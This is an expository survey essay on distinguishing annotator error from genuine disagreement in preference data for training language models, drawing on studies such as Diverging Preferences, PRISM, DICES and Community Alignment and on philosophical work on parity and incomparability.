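Common preference datasets contain little of the information needed to separate error from disagreement. HH-RLHF gives a conversation, two possible replies and the annotator's choice, but does not identify the annotator. InstructGPT's annotators ranked several responses at once. These rankings can show some of the links between choices, but a developer who splits them into anonymous pairs loses those links. HelpSteer2-Preference includes ratings, written justifications and the strength of each preference, but strength does not measure error. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does not assume that the scale it fits recovers annotation noise,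 because disagreement can reflect an unclear task or legitimate differences.

A developer doesn't need the extra data for every pair. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* describes a dataset with ordinary anonymous labels for most pairs and repeated questions for a smaller calibration set. The repeated questions would give an estimate of persistent disagreement for the calibration pairs, but applying that estimate to the other pairs means assuming that people disagree about them in a similar way.

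## Pairs of responses with no correct order

Asking an annotator the same question repeatedly can show that their answer persists, but a persistent answer can be wrong only if the pair of responses has a correct order. Some pairs do. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines pairs on which annotators disagreed. One of its prompts asks about an algorithm for finding a generator of a group, a standard problem in number theory, and a response offers the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. Anyone who ranks that response above a similar one with a suitable algorithm has made a mistake, even if everyone else does the same.

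An error in one response doesn't always determine which is better, though. A thorough war history with one wrong date may still be better than a flawless paragraph, depending on what the reader needs. Many pairs contain no errors, and these can lack a correct order for at least four reasons.

A prompt may allow two readings. One prompt in the study is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). In one response the model introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it shows a command line, as a real server would. Each response fits a different reading, so which is better depends on the reading chosen. The prompt doesn't specify one, so each annotator's guess becomes part of the hidden context.

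Sometimes the choice is a matter of taste. Another prompt asks for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Annotators can fully understand this request and still prefer different recipes. Each annotator may have a firm ranking, but it holds only for that annotator. Cultures can also differ about which answers are acceptable.

Two responses may also be equally good, like two correct solutions that differ only in their variable names. Annotators have no preference between them, but if the form has no tie option, they must pick one, and their choice is recorded as a preference.

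In the hardest pairs, considerations conflict and nothing settles the trade-off. For example, a user might ask what to expect after a parent's dementia diagnosis. Response A describes the usual course of the disease frankly and in full, while Response B is gentler and leaves the late stages until the user asks about them. An annotator may care about both frankness and kindness but have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. This annotator is not indifferent, because either choice gives up something that matters.

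These cases need different remedies. A clarifying question can establish which reading the user meant, and when the choice is a matter of taste, knowing the user can help the developer determine which response that user would prefer. If the responses are equally good, either will do. The conflict between frankness and kindness can remain even after the developer has learned everything about the prompt and the user.

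### What divides annotators

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets of mostly real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, who could declare a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a significant preference.

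By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% of all pairs in HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements and published them.

These rates alone don't show that people want different things. If four annotators agreed about every pair but each had a 10% chance of recording the opposite label, about 34% of pairs would still contain a disagreement. The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset.

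| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the AI model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
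| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes. Length is the most common cause. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors.

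The last row covers errors in the responses, so it is not the share of mistaken labels. Annotators may disagree about such a pair because some of them missed the error, which is a mistake, but they may also all have seen it and disagreed about how much it matters. The list also has no category for careless labelling, so if an annotator clicked the wrong button on the necklace pair, the disagreement would probably be classified under length.

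The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses, but a difference they found, such as one in length, may not have mattered to the annotators. They classified only diverging pairs, so the table can't show whether such differences are rarer among pairs on which annotators agreed. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other, scoring about 0.59 for the exact set of causes on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study is good evidence that most divided pairs contain something over which sensible people could disagree, but weaker evidence that this is why the annotators disagreed.

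Two of the four reasons are easy to find in the table. Unclear prompts have their own row, and most of the style rows concern taste. Equally good responses have no row, partly because the definition excludes pairs on which nobody had a significant preference. Disagreements about refusals could produce the same labels whether they come from people who find the choice easy but want opposite things, or from people who feel torn between being useful and avoiding harm.

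### How reward models score divided pairs

If a pair has no correct order, one might want a reward model to give the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and tested them on 500 other pairs per dataset. One model learned to predict the combined 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better response, 1.22 points on diverging pairs, and 1.34 points on pairs with significant preferences in both directions. The average difference was 0.86 points when most annotators had called a tie.

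The researchers then tried to use small gaps to detect divided pairs. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The models that give each response a single score achieved between 0.40 and 0.49, and training on every individual label instead of the majority label made little difference. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, had the lowest AUROC and tended to give divided pairs larger gaps than agreed ones.

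Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model fitted to all the labels could give an evenly divided pair a reward gap of zero, but these models didn't learn to do so. Perhaps the two responses in a divided pair often differ in obvious ways, such as length, and the models had learned to give those features a large effect on the reward.

Distributional preference learning fits a mean and a standard deviation for each response's score. The original version learns only from which response the annotator chose. Zhang and colleagues' version also uses ties and the strength of each preference, and it did better than the original. It treats two responses as tied if their scores differ by less than 0.5, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger difference as a significant preference. These thresholds fix the scale of the scores, which choices alone can't do.

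They also help distinguish equally good responses from divisive ones. Suppose two responses have independent scores with equal means. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will declare a tie. If both are 1, it predicts 28% ties and 29% significant preferences, with the latter split evenly between the two responses. A forced choice would produce an even split in both cases.

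To detect division, the researchers took the gap between the means and subtracted a multiple of the two standard deviations, so a low result indicated a divisive pair. This gave an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.549 and 0.573 for the original version. A third type of model, which predicts how many annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The new mean-and-variance model predicted individual choices as well as the Bradley–Terry models did. But at an AUROC of 0.615, it rates a divided pair as less divisive than an agreed one 38% of the time, which is too often for a developer to rely on it when deciding which labels to discard.

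The AI judge in this study had a similar problem. It named a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs where annotators diverged (73.8%) as on pairs with an agreed winner (73.1%). When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A developer might reasonably decide that a model should refuse whenever some users would want it to. Such a judge would give the model lower scores for following that policy, even though people disagree about whether the policy is wrong.

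### Incomparability and parity

The frank and the gentle response may not be equally good just because an annotator can't rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* summarises an argument for this from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person has to choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but that doesn't seem right either.

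Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. It applies directly to responses. Let A+ be response A with one clumsy sentence rewritten. The argument has three premises:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. The second and third premises rule that out, so A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

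No reward can satisfy all three premises. The first requires r(A) = r(B) and the second requires r(A+) > r(A), so r(A+) must exceed r(B), which contradicts the third. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz argues more generally that a single number for each item can't represent this relationship, but allows that lists of numbers might. With separate scores for frankness, kindness and style, A+ can match A on the first two and beat it on the third, while neither A nor A+ beats B on all three.

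However, choices that fit the three premises would not prove that A and B have no order. Even if every response has a definite average value, correlated errors can make almost everyone prefer A+ to A while annotators split nearly evenly between A+ and B, as with the near-copies of a response on car-free streets. For example, 50% might prefer A to B and 51% might prefer A+ to B. Detecting so small a difference with reasonable confidence would take about 10,000 labels.

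According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Luce published a version of this argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

Philosophers who accept the argument disagree about how A and B are related. Raz took such options to be incomparable. Chang argues that many of them are comparable by a fourth relation, which Chang calls being "on a par". Chang's argument uses a series of responses that begins with B and grows slightly less kind at each step, until the last is curt and unhelpful. That last response is clearly worse than A, and therefore comparable to it. Chang claims that a small change in one respect can't turn two very different but comparable items into incomparable ones. If so, every response in the series is comparable to A, including B.

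Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning exploits the vagueness of "comparable". A single grain isn't a heap, even though removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Chang also restricts the claim to considerations that we can balance against one another. Sometimes we can't, as when economists refuse to compare one person's well-being with another's and call one state better than another only if somebody gains and nobody loses. If two people's well-being is 10 and 9 in one state and 9 and 10 in another, this rule ranks neither state above the other. Raising the 9 in the second state to 10 makes it better than the first, so a small change can create comparability. A developer who refuses to weigh one user's interests against another's could find two responses incomparable in this way even if each user clearly prefers one.

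### The replies from ignorance and vagueness

A defender of a true reward can reply that either A or B is better, or they are exactly equal, and we just don't know which. Chang answers with a choice between coffee and tea. A drinker who has tasted both may judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but still not better than the coffee. The drinker doesn't seem to be missing any information, since the question is only which tastes better to them.

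This answer works well for matters of taste but is less convincing for the two responses about dementia, because an annotator has no special authority over which would be better for the user. For such cases, Chang imagines a committee that studies the work of two philosophers exhaustively and concludes that neither is more talented. Its members have positive evidence for that judgement, not just a lack of evidence against it. Anyone who thinks they are wrong should explain why careful judges so often make the same mistake. But annotators rarely have a committee's time or information, so for many pairs ignorance may still be the better explanation.

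Another reply is that "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether A is better than B, worse than B or equally good. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from this indeterminacy. The philosopher John Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. But his proof depends on a principle to which other philosophers have found counterexamples, and Rabinowicz also doubts it.

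Chang replies that we settle the two kinds of case differently. We may as well toss a coin to decide whether a borderline man counts as bald, and two people who classify him differently have no real dispute. But a coin toss would be inappropriate for deciding whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, and people who give different answers can still argue about who is right. Someone who thinks "better" is vague would need to explain why its borderline cases leave something to argue about when those of "bald" do not.

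These positions differ on which labels count as noise. If we are merely ignorant, A and B have a correct order or are exactly equal. When there is a correct order, every label for the worse response is an error, although nobody can identify it. If A and B are incomparable or on a par, neither label is an error. If "better" is vague, the claim that a label is wrong is neither true nor false until somebody makes the word more precise, which annotation guidelines can do. For example, a rule that frankness takes priority over kindness in medical answers would put A first. A label for B would then break the rule, but this would not show that A was the better response before the rule was made.

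### Conflict within one person

Annotators have to give an answer, whatever philosophers decide. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* models a person as having several priorities, each with its own weight and complete ranking of the options. The model adds up the evidence for each option separately. The total of the two sums measures how much is at stake for the person, and the difference between them measures how clear the choice is. The person is indifferent if the total is too low, and in conflict if the total is high enough but the difference is too small a fraction of it.

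For example, suppose a person gives frankness and kindness a weight of one half each. Response A leads by 0.8 on frankness and B leads by 0.8 on kindness, so the evidence is 0.4 on each side. In a second comparison, between two copies of A that differ only in punctuation, the evidence is 0.005 on each side. The difference is zero in both comparisons, but the total is 0.8 in the first and 0.01 in the second. If the person needs a total of at least 0.02 to care and a lead of at least a quarter of the total to decide, the first comparison produces conflict and the second produces indifference.

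The small improvement also fits this model. If the rewritten sentence makes A+ franker than A, the evidence might be 0.45 for A+ and 0.4 for B. The lead of 0.05 is only 6% of the total, so the person remains in conflict. But when A+ is compared with A, there is 0.05 of evidence for A+ and none against it, so the person easily chooses A+.

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which both thresholds are zero and a pair can be judged on each priority without regard to other decisions. Only the difference between the two sums then affects the choice. When that difference is zero, the model predicts an even split, whether the person finds the options nearly identical or struggles to choose between them. A developer who sees a person choose A once and B once can easily mistake the conflict for random error.

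There is some evidence that people experience such conflict. The paper examined transcripts of interviews in which 20 people each compared three pairs of candidates for a kidney transplant. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as arguing back and forth or correcting themselves. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." These were life-and-death choices, so conflict is probably rarer when annotators compare, say, two answers about necklaces.

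People who are undecided may follow a rule rather than choose at random when they have to choose. The paper simulated people who resolved indecision by tossing a coin, following their most important priority, or favouring the candidate most like themselves. A learning algorithm that assumed the Bradley–Terry model then estimated the weight of each priority. Its errors were between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. Coin tosses added no consistent bias, but the other two methods did. For instance, when people followed their top priority, the algorithm overestimated how much they cared about it.

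The estimated weights still led to good decisions on average, losing between 0.5% and 2.6% of the value at stake. In the worst decision, the loss was 17% for people who followed their top priority, 21% for those who tossed a coin and 39% for those who favoured candidates like themselves. Treating forced choices as random noise may therefore do little harm in ordinary cases but serious harm in a few difficult ones.

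Letting people report that they are undecided avoids these distortions and gives the algorithm information. A report of conflict shows that the competing priorities carry similar weight, which narrows the range of possible weights more than another forced choice might. With both thresholds at 0.4, an algorithm that used these reports needed about 25 questions to bring its error below 0.05, on a scale with a maximum of 2. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014. An algorithm that received only decisive answers, from simulated people who followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, still had an error of 0.16. Discarding undecided answers gave a larger error, 0.34, because the discarded questions were not a random sample.

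Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference barely changed the speed of learning, so a single "undecided" button would have been enough. The button may help less with real people, who might press it to avoid the effort of deciding. The algorithm also chose each question to be as informative as possible, so developers who collect labels on a fixed set of pairs will probably see smaller gains.

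An undecided button would not help when the correct order of a pair depends on decisions made elsewhere. The paper gives an example with two identical goods and two possible recipients. Suppose one recipient is a relative of the person answering, the other is a stranger, and the person gives equality 90% of the weight and family 10%. If the person knew who would get the second good, they would give the first to the other recipient. Without that information, equality gives no reason to prefer either recipient, so the answer reflects only the slight preference for family. The same happens with the second good. An algorithm that scores each decision separately will therefore give both goods to the relative, an outcome worth 0.10 to this person, when one good each would be worth 0.95.

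The paper proves that comparisons of this kind can't identify the weight of such a priority, so collecting more of them would not reveal the mistake. A similar problem could arise for language models if a user wants a chatbot to joke about all political parties equally often. Which of two jokes about different parties is better would then depend on the jokes the chatbot tells other users, which annotators don't see when they compare two responses. The paper suggests asking people directly what their priorities are and using their answers to interpret their choices.

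## Disagreement between cultural and demographic groups

Two responses can have no ranking that is correct for everyone but a clear ranking within each group. Suppose all city residents prefer response A on car-free streets, all villagers prefer response B because they drive to work, and every annotator mistakenly records the response they don't prefer 5% of the time. If 80% of the annotators live in the city, A is the majority label. City residents contradict that label only by mistake, so their noise rate is 5%, while villagers contradict it whenever they record their preference correctly, so their rate is 95%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 23%.

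| Villagers' share of annotators | Majority label | Noise among city residents | Noise among villagers | Overall noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | A | 5% | No villagers | 5% |
| 20% | A | 5% | 95% | 23% |
| 50% | Tie, settled for A | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| 80% | B | 95% | 5% | 23% |

Annotators are equally careful in every row, so the differences in measured noise come entirely from which annotators were recruited. If the smaller group makes up a share m of the annotators and everyone errs at rate e, the measured noise rate is e + m(1 − 2e).

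If villagers make up 20% of the annotators, 23 of every 100 labels contradict the majority. Nineteen of these are sincere choices by villagers, and four are mistakes by city residents. The other 77 labels include one mistake by a villager, which counts as correct because it favors A. A developer who discards the 23 labels would keep only the mistaken label from the villagers.

The developer could instead compare each label with the majority in the annotator's own group. Both groups then have a noise rate of 5%, whatever their shares. But this rate matches the rate of mistakes only if the members of each group agree. If 60% of villagers prefer B and 40% prefer A, the noise rate for villagers is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 95% = 41%, although they still make mistakes only 5% of the time.

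### Malaysian judgements of acceptable answers

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the date of Malaysia's independence to illustrate the problem. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963. Both dates are historically meaningful, and someone from Sabah may have good reason to answer 1963. If a developer trains a model towards whichever date more annotators choose, the other date looks like an error.

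Chua and colleagues recruited Malaysians from Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous backgrounds to see how often people accept more than one answer. They based prompts on topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and had three language models respond to each. Participants marked each response acceptable or not and gave a reason. The final data covers 20 participants and 107 prompts, with three participants per prompt. On 85 prompts, or 79%, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more participants.

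That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because participants accepted 65% of all responses. Random acceptance at that rate would give about 80% of prompts two or more responses with majority support. The written reasons are more informative. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted pragmatic advice about corporate practice. Two also accepted a response about national identity and language because it explained the tension between that identity and business norms.

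Someone who accepts two responses may also prefer one of them. The study cannot show that ethnic or regional groups accept different answers, because the researchers assigned participants to prompts at random and some demographic categories contained only one person. They present the study as a demonstration that the problem can arise, not as an estimate of how common it is in Malaysia.

A 2024 Merdeka Center survey of young Malaysians, cited by Chua and colleagues, does show a division between groups. It asked about privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous peoples. Overall, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. If noise meant disagreement with the most common answer overall, about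 half of these answers would be noise. The rate would be lower if each answer were compared with the majority view in the respondent's own group, but it would still be 27% among Malay respondents and 35% among those from East Malaysia.

### What PRISM shows about identity

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, linked ratings of chatbots to the people who gave them. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including samples of 300 each in the United Kingdom and the United States matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Participants described their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI, then held about six conversations each: two on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the first message, and participants rated each answer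 on a sliding scale. *PRISM-X* (2026) still uses the data because few other datasets suit research on personalised models.

Identity had some influence on what people discussed. Kirk and colleagues estimated how gender, age, region, ethnicity and religion affected the chance of choosing each of 22 topics. Of these effects, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people, for instance, talked more about elections and travel. But most clusters of similar prompts came from demographically mixed groups.

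Preferences between models also varied by region. Among participants in Africa, one model ranked seven places higher than overall, and among those in Asia, another ranked seven places lower. Some of this may be chance, because random samples of 100 participants also gave unstable rankings. But people who asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different responses, so differences in topic do not explain all the disagreement.

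The choice of annotators mattered even though identity predicted little. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 100 Americans, with each panel choosing one model for everyone. Compared with representative panels, all-white panels tended to choose models that the population as a whole rated higher but non-white participants rated lower. An average over the whole population would have hidden that loss. No model was popular with everyone, and even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice out of four.

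Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what PRISM participants wrote about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and 23% asked for some kind of helpfulness or friendliness. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for this. If there were equal numbers of men and women, about 17% of men and 29% of women would have done so. That difference is large relative to the average, but it would still mean that about seven in ten women did not ask for helpfulness or friendliness.

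Some regional differences were larger. Participants from Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, such as admitting uncertainty. The analysis was exploratory, and people wrote only what came to mind, so those who didn't request a feature may still have wanted it. Participants also used the same word to mean different things. Some used "truthfulness" to mean claims with reliable sources, some to mean hearing all sides, and others to mean a willingness to state unpopular views.

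### Safety ratings

PRISM participants mostly rated answers to their own prompts, so their judgements are hard to compare directly. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *DICES Dataset* by having every rater in one part of their study judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The raters, all in the United States, answered questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation and other risks. A second part covered 990 conversations and included raters in India.

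The researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters from the first part, using criteria such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These criteria do not depend on agreement with the majority, so they can catch carelessness without penalising an unusual opinion. They could still wrongly remove a rater who sincerely considered every conversation safe.

Among the remaining 104 raters, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than members of other racial or ethnic groups did. *GRASP* (2023) divides agreement within a group by agreement between that group and everyone else, so a ratio of 1 means that members agree with one another no more than with outsiders. In the 350-conversation data, the ratio was 1.14 for Latine raters and 1.26 for White men. These differences are modest, and the figure for White men comes from a small group, since the sample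 had only 25 White raters of any gender.

Broad categories can also hide differences that run in opposite directions. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, a 2023 statistical analysis of such ratings, found no clear effect of race or gender taken separately, but strong effects of their combination. Among Asian raters, women reported fewer safety risks than men, while among White and South Asian raters, women reported more. An average over all women would partly cancel these differences. Finer categories reveal the differences but leave fewer people in each. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for 120 raters, ten for each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, before any division by gender.

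### Differences within countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people that tested whether country predicts preferences. The survey used nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each from Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Participants saw everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help talking to a parent, and chose among four responses. On most prompts, the responses differed along one of two dimensions that social scientists had derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression.

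These dimensions are known for separating countries, but they accounted for little of the variation between countries in the survey. People differed substantially within every country. Most preferences were close to a balance between the two ends, but many people clearly leaned towards one. A model that gave all Indians traditional answers and all French people secular ones would therefore fail many people in both countries. The result might differ for more contentious prompts or for values the researchers did not test.

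Annotators can express such differences only if the responses differ in the same ways. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who says, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both responses in a pair are secular, someone who wanted a religious reply must choose on some other basis, and the label doesn't record that preference. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking the model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

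The difference also affected training. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge label PRISM prompts according to one chosen value at a time. Fine-tuning barely moved models towards that value when responses were sampled in the usual way, even though a single judge had supplied all the labels. With the more varied responses, the same judge preferred the fine-tuned models to the original ones about 70% to 90% of the time. A developer who saw only the first result might have blamed noisy annotators, when the problem was that the responses were too similar.

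The researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can measure how opinions differ on a single prompt. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

### How annotators and aggregation change a trained model

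Differences between annotators affect users only if they persist after training. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person scored five responses to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each response.

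Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated responses 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, so the differences in opinion are smaller than they sound. If 50% of women called a response toxic, about 45% of men would. If 50% of White participants called a response emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would. Country had no significant effect on ratings of any of the five qualities.

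Members of the same group often disagreed with one another. Agreement within groups about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both careless ratings and differences of opinion lower these scores.

The researchers then trained seven small language models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of data from contrasting groups. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

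The annotators' demographics therefore measurably affected the trained models. However, these scores do not establish which model served which group better, because GPT-4o-mini applied one standard of emotional awareness throughout, which two experts had checked on only 50 responses. Black participants might have given higher scores to the model trained on their own ratings. Testing this would have required asking people from each group to judge the trained models.

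The method for handling disagreement had a larger effect. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings, using five methods to handle conflicting ones.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score from the original model |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
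| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information. The amount of data could explain part of the difference between methods, because raters agreed fully on only about 15% of responses. The method that used only those responses therefore had little training data, unless the researchers compensated for this. But averaging also reduces several ratings to one, and it did almost as well as keeping them all. An average changes when a single rater finds a response very toxic, even if the majority rating stays the same.

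Training also reduced toxicity less when the ratings had only two options. The toxicity score fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale and by 0.198 with a binary version. The binary version merged answers from the five-point scale and dropped neutral ones, so people asked a yes-or-no question from the start might have answered differently. Both comparisons measured how much less toxic the models became according to one AI judge, so neither shows that the models represented minority opinions better.

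### Weak predictions and stereotypes

Two objections to using group labels are that they explain too little to be useful and that they encourage developers to stereotype people. The evidence largely supports the first objection. People within a country, gender or ethnic group disagree widely, and most of the measured differences between groups are small.

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) examines how well a language model predicts an annotator's judgement when given that person's demographic attributes. Beyond some point, adding attributes can make the predictions agree less with people's actual answers. The strength of demographic effects in the human labels also did not indicate how well the predictions would match them. These results may reflect crude assumptions in the model as well as the limits of demographic data.

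Small differences can still change a majority label. Suppose 52% of women and 47% of men consider a response toxic, a gap of the size Ali and colleagues found. A large panel that is three-quarters women would label it toxic, with 50.75% in favor, while one that is three-quarters men would not, with 48.25%. The majority labels would differ even though knowing a person's gender would hardly help predict their answer.

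A developer can therefore use group labels to check a noise filter without using them to predict what individuals want. In the example with city residents and villagers, the villagers are 20% of the annotators but give 83% of the labels that contradict the majority. If those labels were all random mistakes, villagers would account for about 20% of them. The gap is a reason to investigate before discarding anything. The villagers may share a misunderstanding rather than a set of values, but the developer can check this without assuming that they all think alike.

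Outsiders can rarely make this check for commercial models. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. The paper recommends recruiting annotators who reflect the diversity of the people a model will serve and releasing their individual labels.

### Preferences based on error or prejudice

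A group's preference can be real and still rest on false beliefs. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 PRISM conversations and found factual claims in 12. Nine of those 12 contained at least one error, and in two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also report that another user, who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines, considered the factually correct replies propaganda. These are individual cases, but a group can share a false belief too.

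A group-relative definition cannot detect an error that the whole group shares. If every villager chose response B because of a false rumour that response A would ban ambulances, their labels would agree as closely as before, and their measured noise would still be 5%. A developer has to check whether the rumour is true. Checking the facts can also prevent a minority's answer from being counted as an error. 1957 and 1963 both refer to real events in Malaysia's history, so neither answer is wrong merely because fewer people choose it.

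Someone may also prefer a gentler answer about vaccines because it acknowledges their fears, even though it contains a false statement. The developer can correct the statement and ask the person to choose again. If they still prefer that answer, the error was not the reason.

Prejudice is harder because there may be no false statement to correct. An annotator who prefers a response that insults an ethnic group may understand the response perfectly and choose it every time. The label then accurately records the annotator's preference, so it is not preference noise. A developer can still refuse to train on it because of the harm to others, but that is a moral decision about which preferences to serve. Kirk and colleagues ask whether there should be limits on "legitimate" human feedback, and they recommend being open about disagreements before deciding how to aggregate them.

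If the developer calls prejudiced labels noise, the decision to reject them looks like a technical correction and is harder for others to challenge. Majority voting would not be a substitute for making that decision openly, since the majority may hold the prejudice. If most annotators see nothing wrong with an insult and the few who object belong to the group it targets, a majority-based filter would remove the objections and keep the prejudice.

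## Inconsistent answers from the same person

A villager who always chooses response B on car-free streets may disagree with the majority, but would contradict their own answer only by choosing B on Monday and A on Thursday, for example. Self-contradiction looks like the best candidate for noise that needs no shared truth, because it can be found by comparing each person's answers with each other, without a correct order or a majority vote. On this definition, a label is noisy to the extent that the same person would not repeat it.

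The definition assumes that the person has a preference that the label can fail to match, and that the question is still the same when it is asked again. Removing the noise by collecting more labels also requires the contradictions to cancel out. Survey researchers and psychologists found reasons to doubt these assumptions long before anyone trained a language model on human choices.

### Answers without an opinion

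Some people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) compared the same Americans' answers to the same policy questions at two-year intervals. The correlation between successive answers was only about 0.3 to 0.5, although the overall split hardly changed. Answers four years apart typically correlated as strongly as answers two years apart. Gradual changes of mind can't easily explain this, because if two years of drift reduced the correlation to 0.4, four years should reduce it to about 0.16.

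Converse fitted the data with a model in which nobody changes their mind. One group holds fixed opinions, and everyone else answers as if tossing a coin. Researchers now call these random answers non-attitudes. If some preference labels are non-attitudes, a developer could discard them without losing information about anyone's preferences.

However, people who all have opinions but report them carelessly could produce the same correlations. As with repeated preference labels, a population in which 60% answer at random and the rest hold fixed opinions contradicts itself as often as one in which everyone misreports a fixed opinion 18% of the time. If the question divides opinion evenly, a third round doesn't distinguish the two populations, because 55% of either would give the same answer three times. A fourth round does, because 22.5% of the first population would split their answers two and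 two, compared with 13.5% of the second. With enough repeats, each careless person's most frequent answer would reveal their opinion, but people who answer at random have no opinion to reveal.

### Preferences that depend on the question

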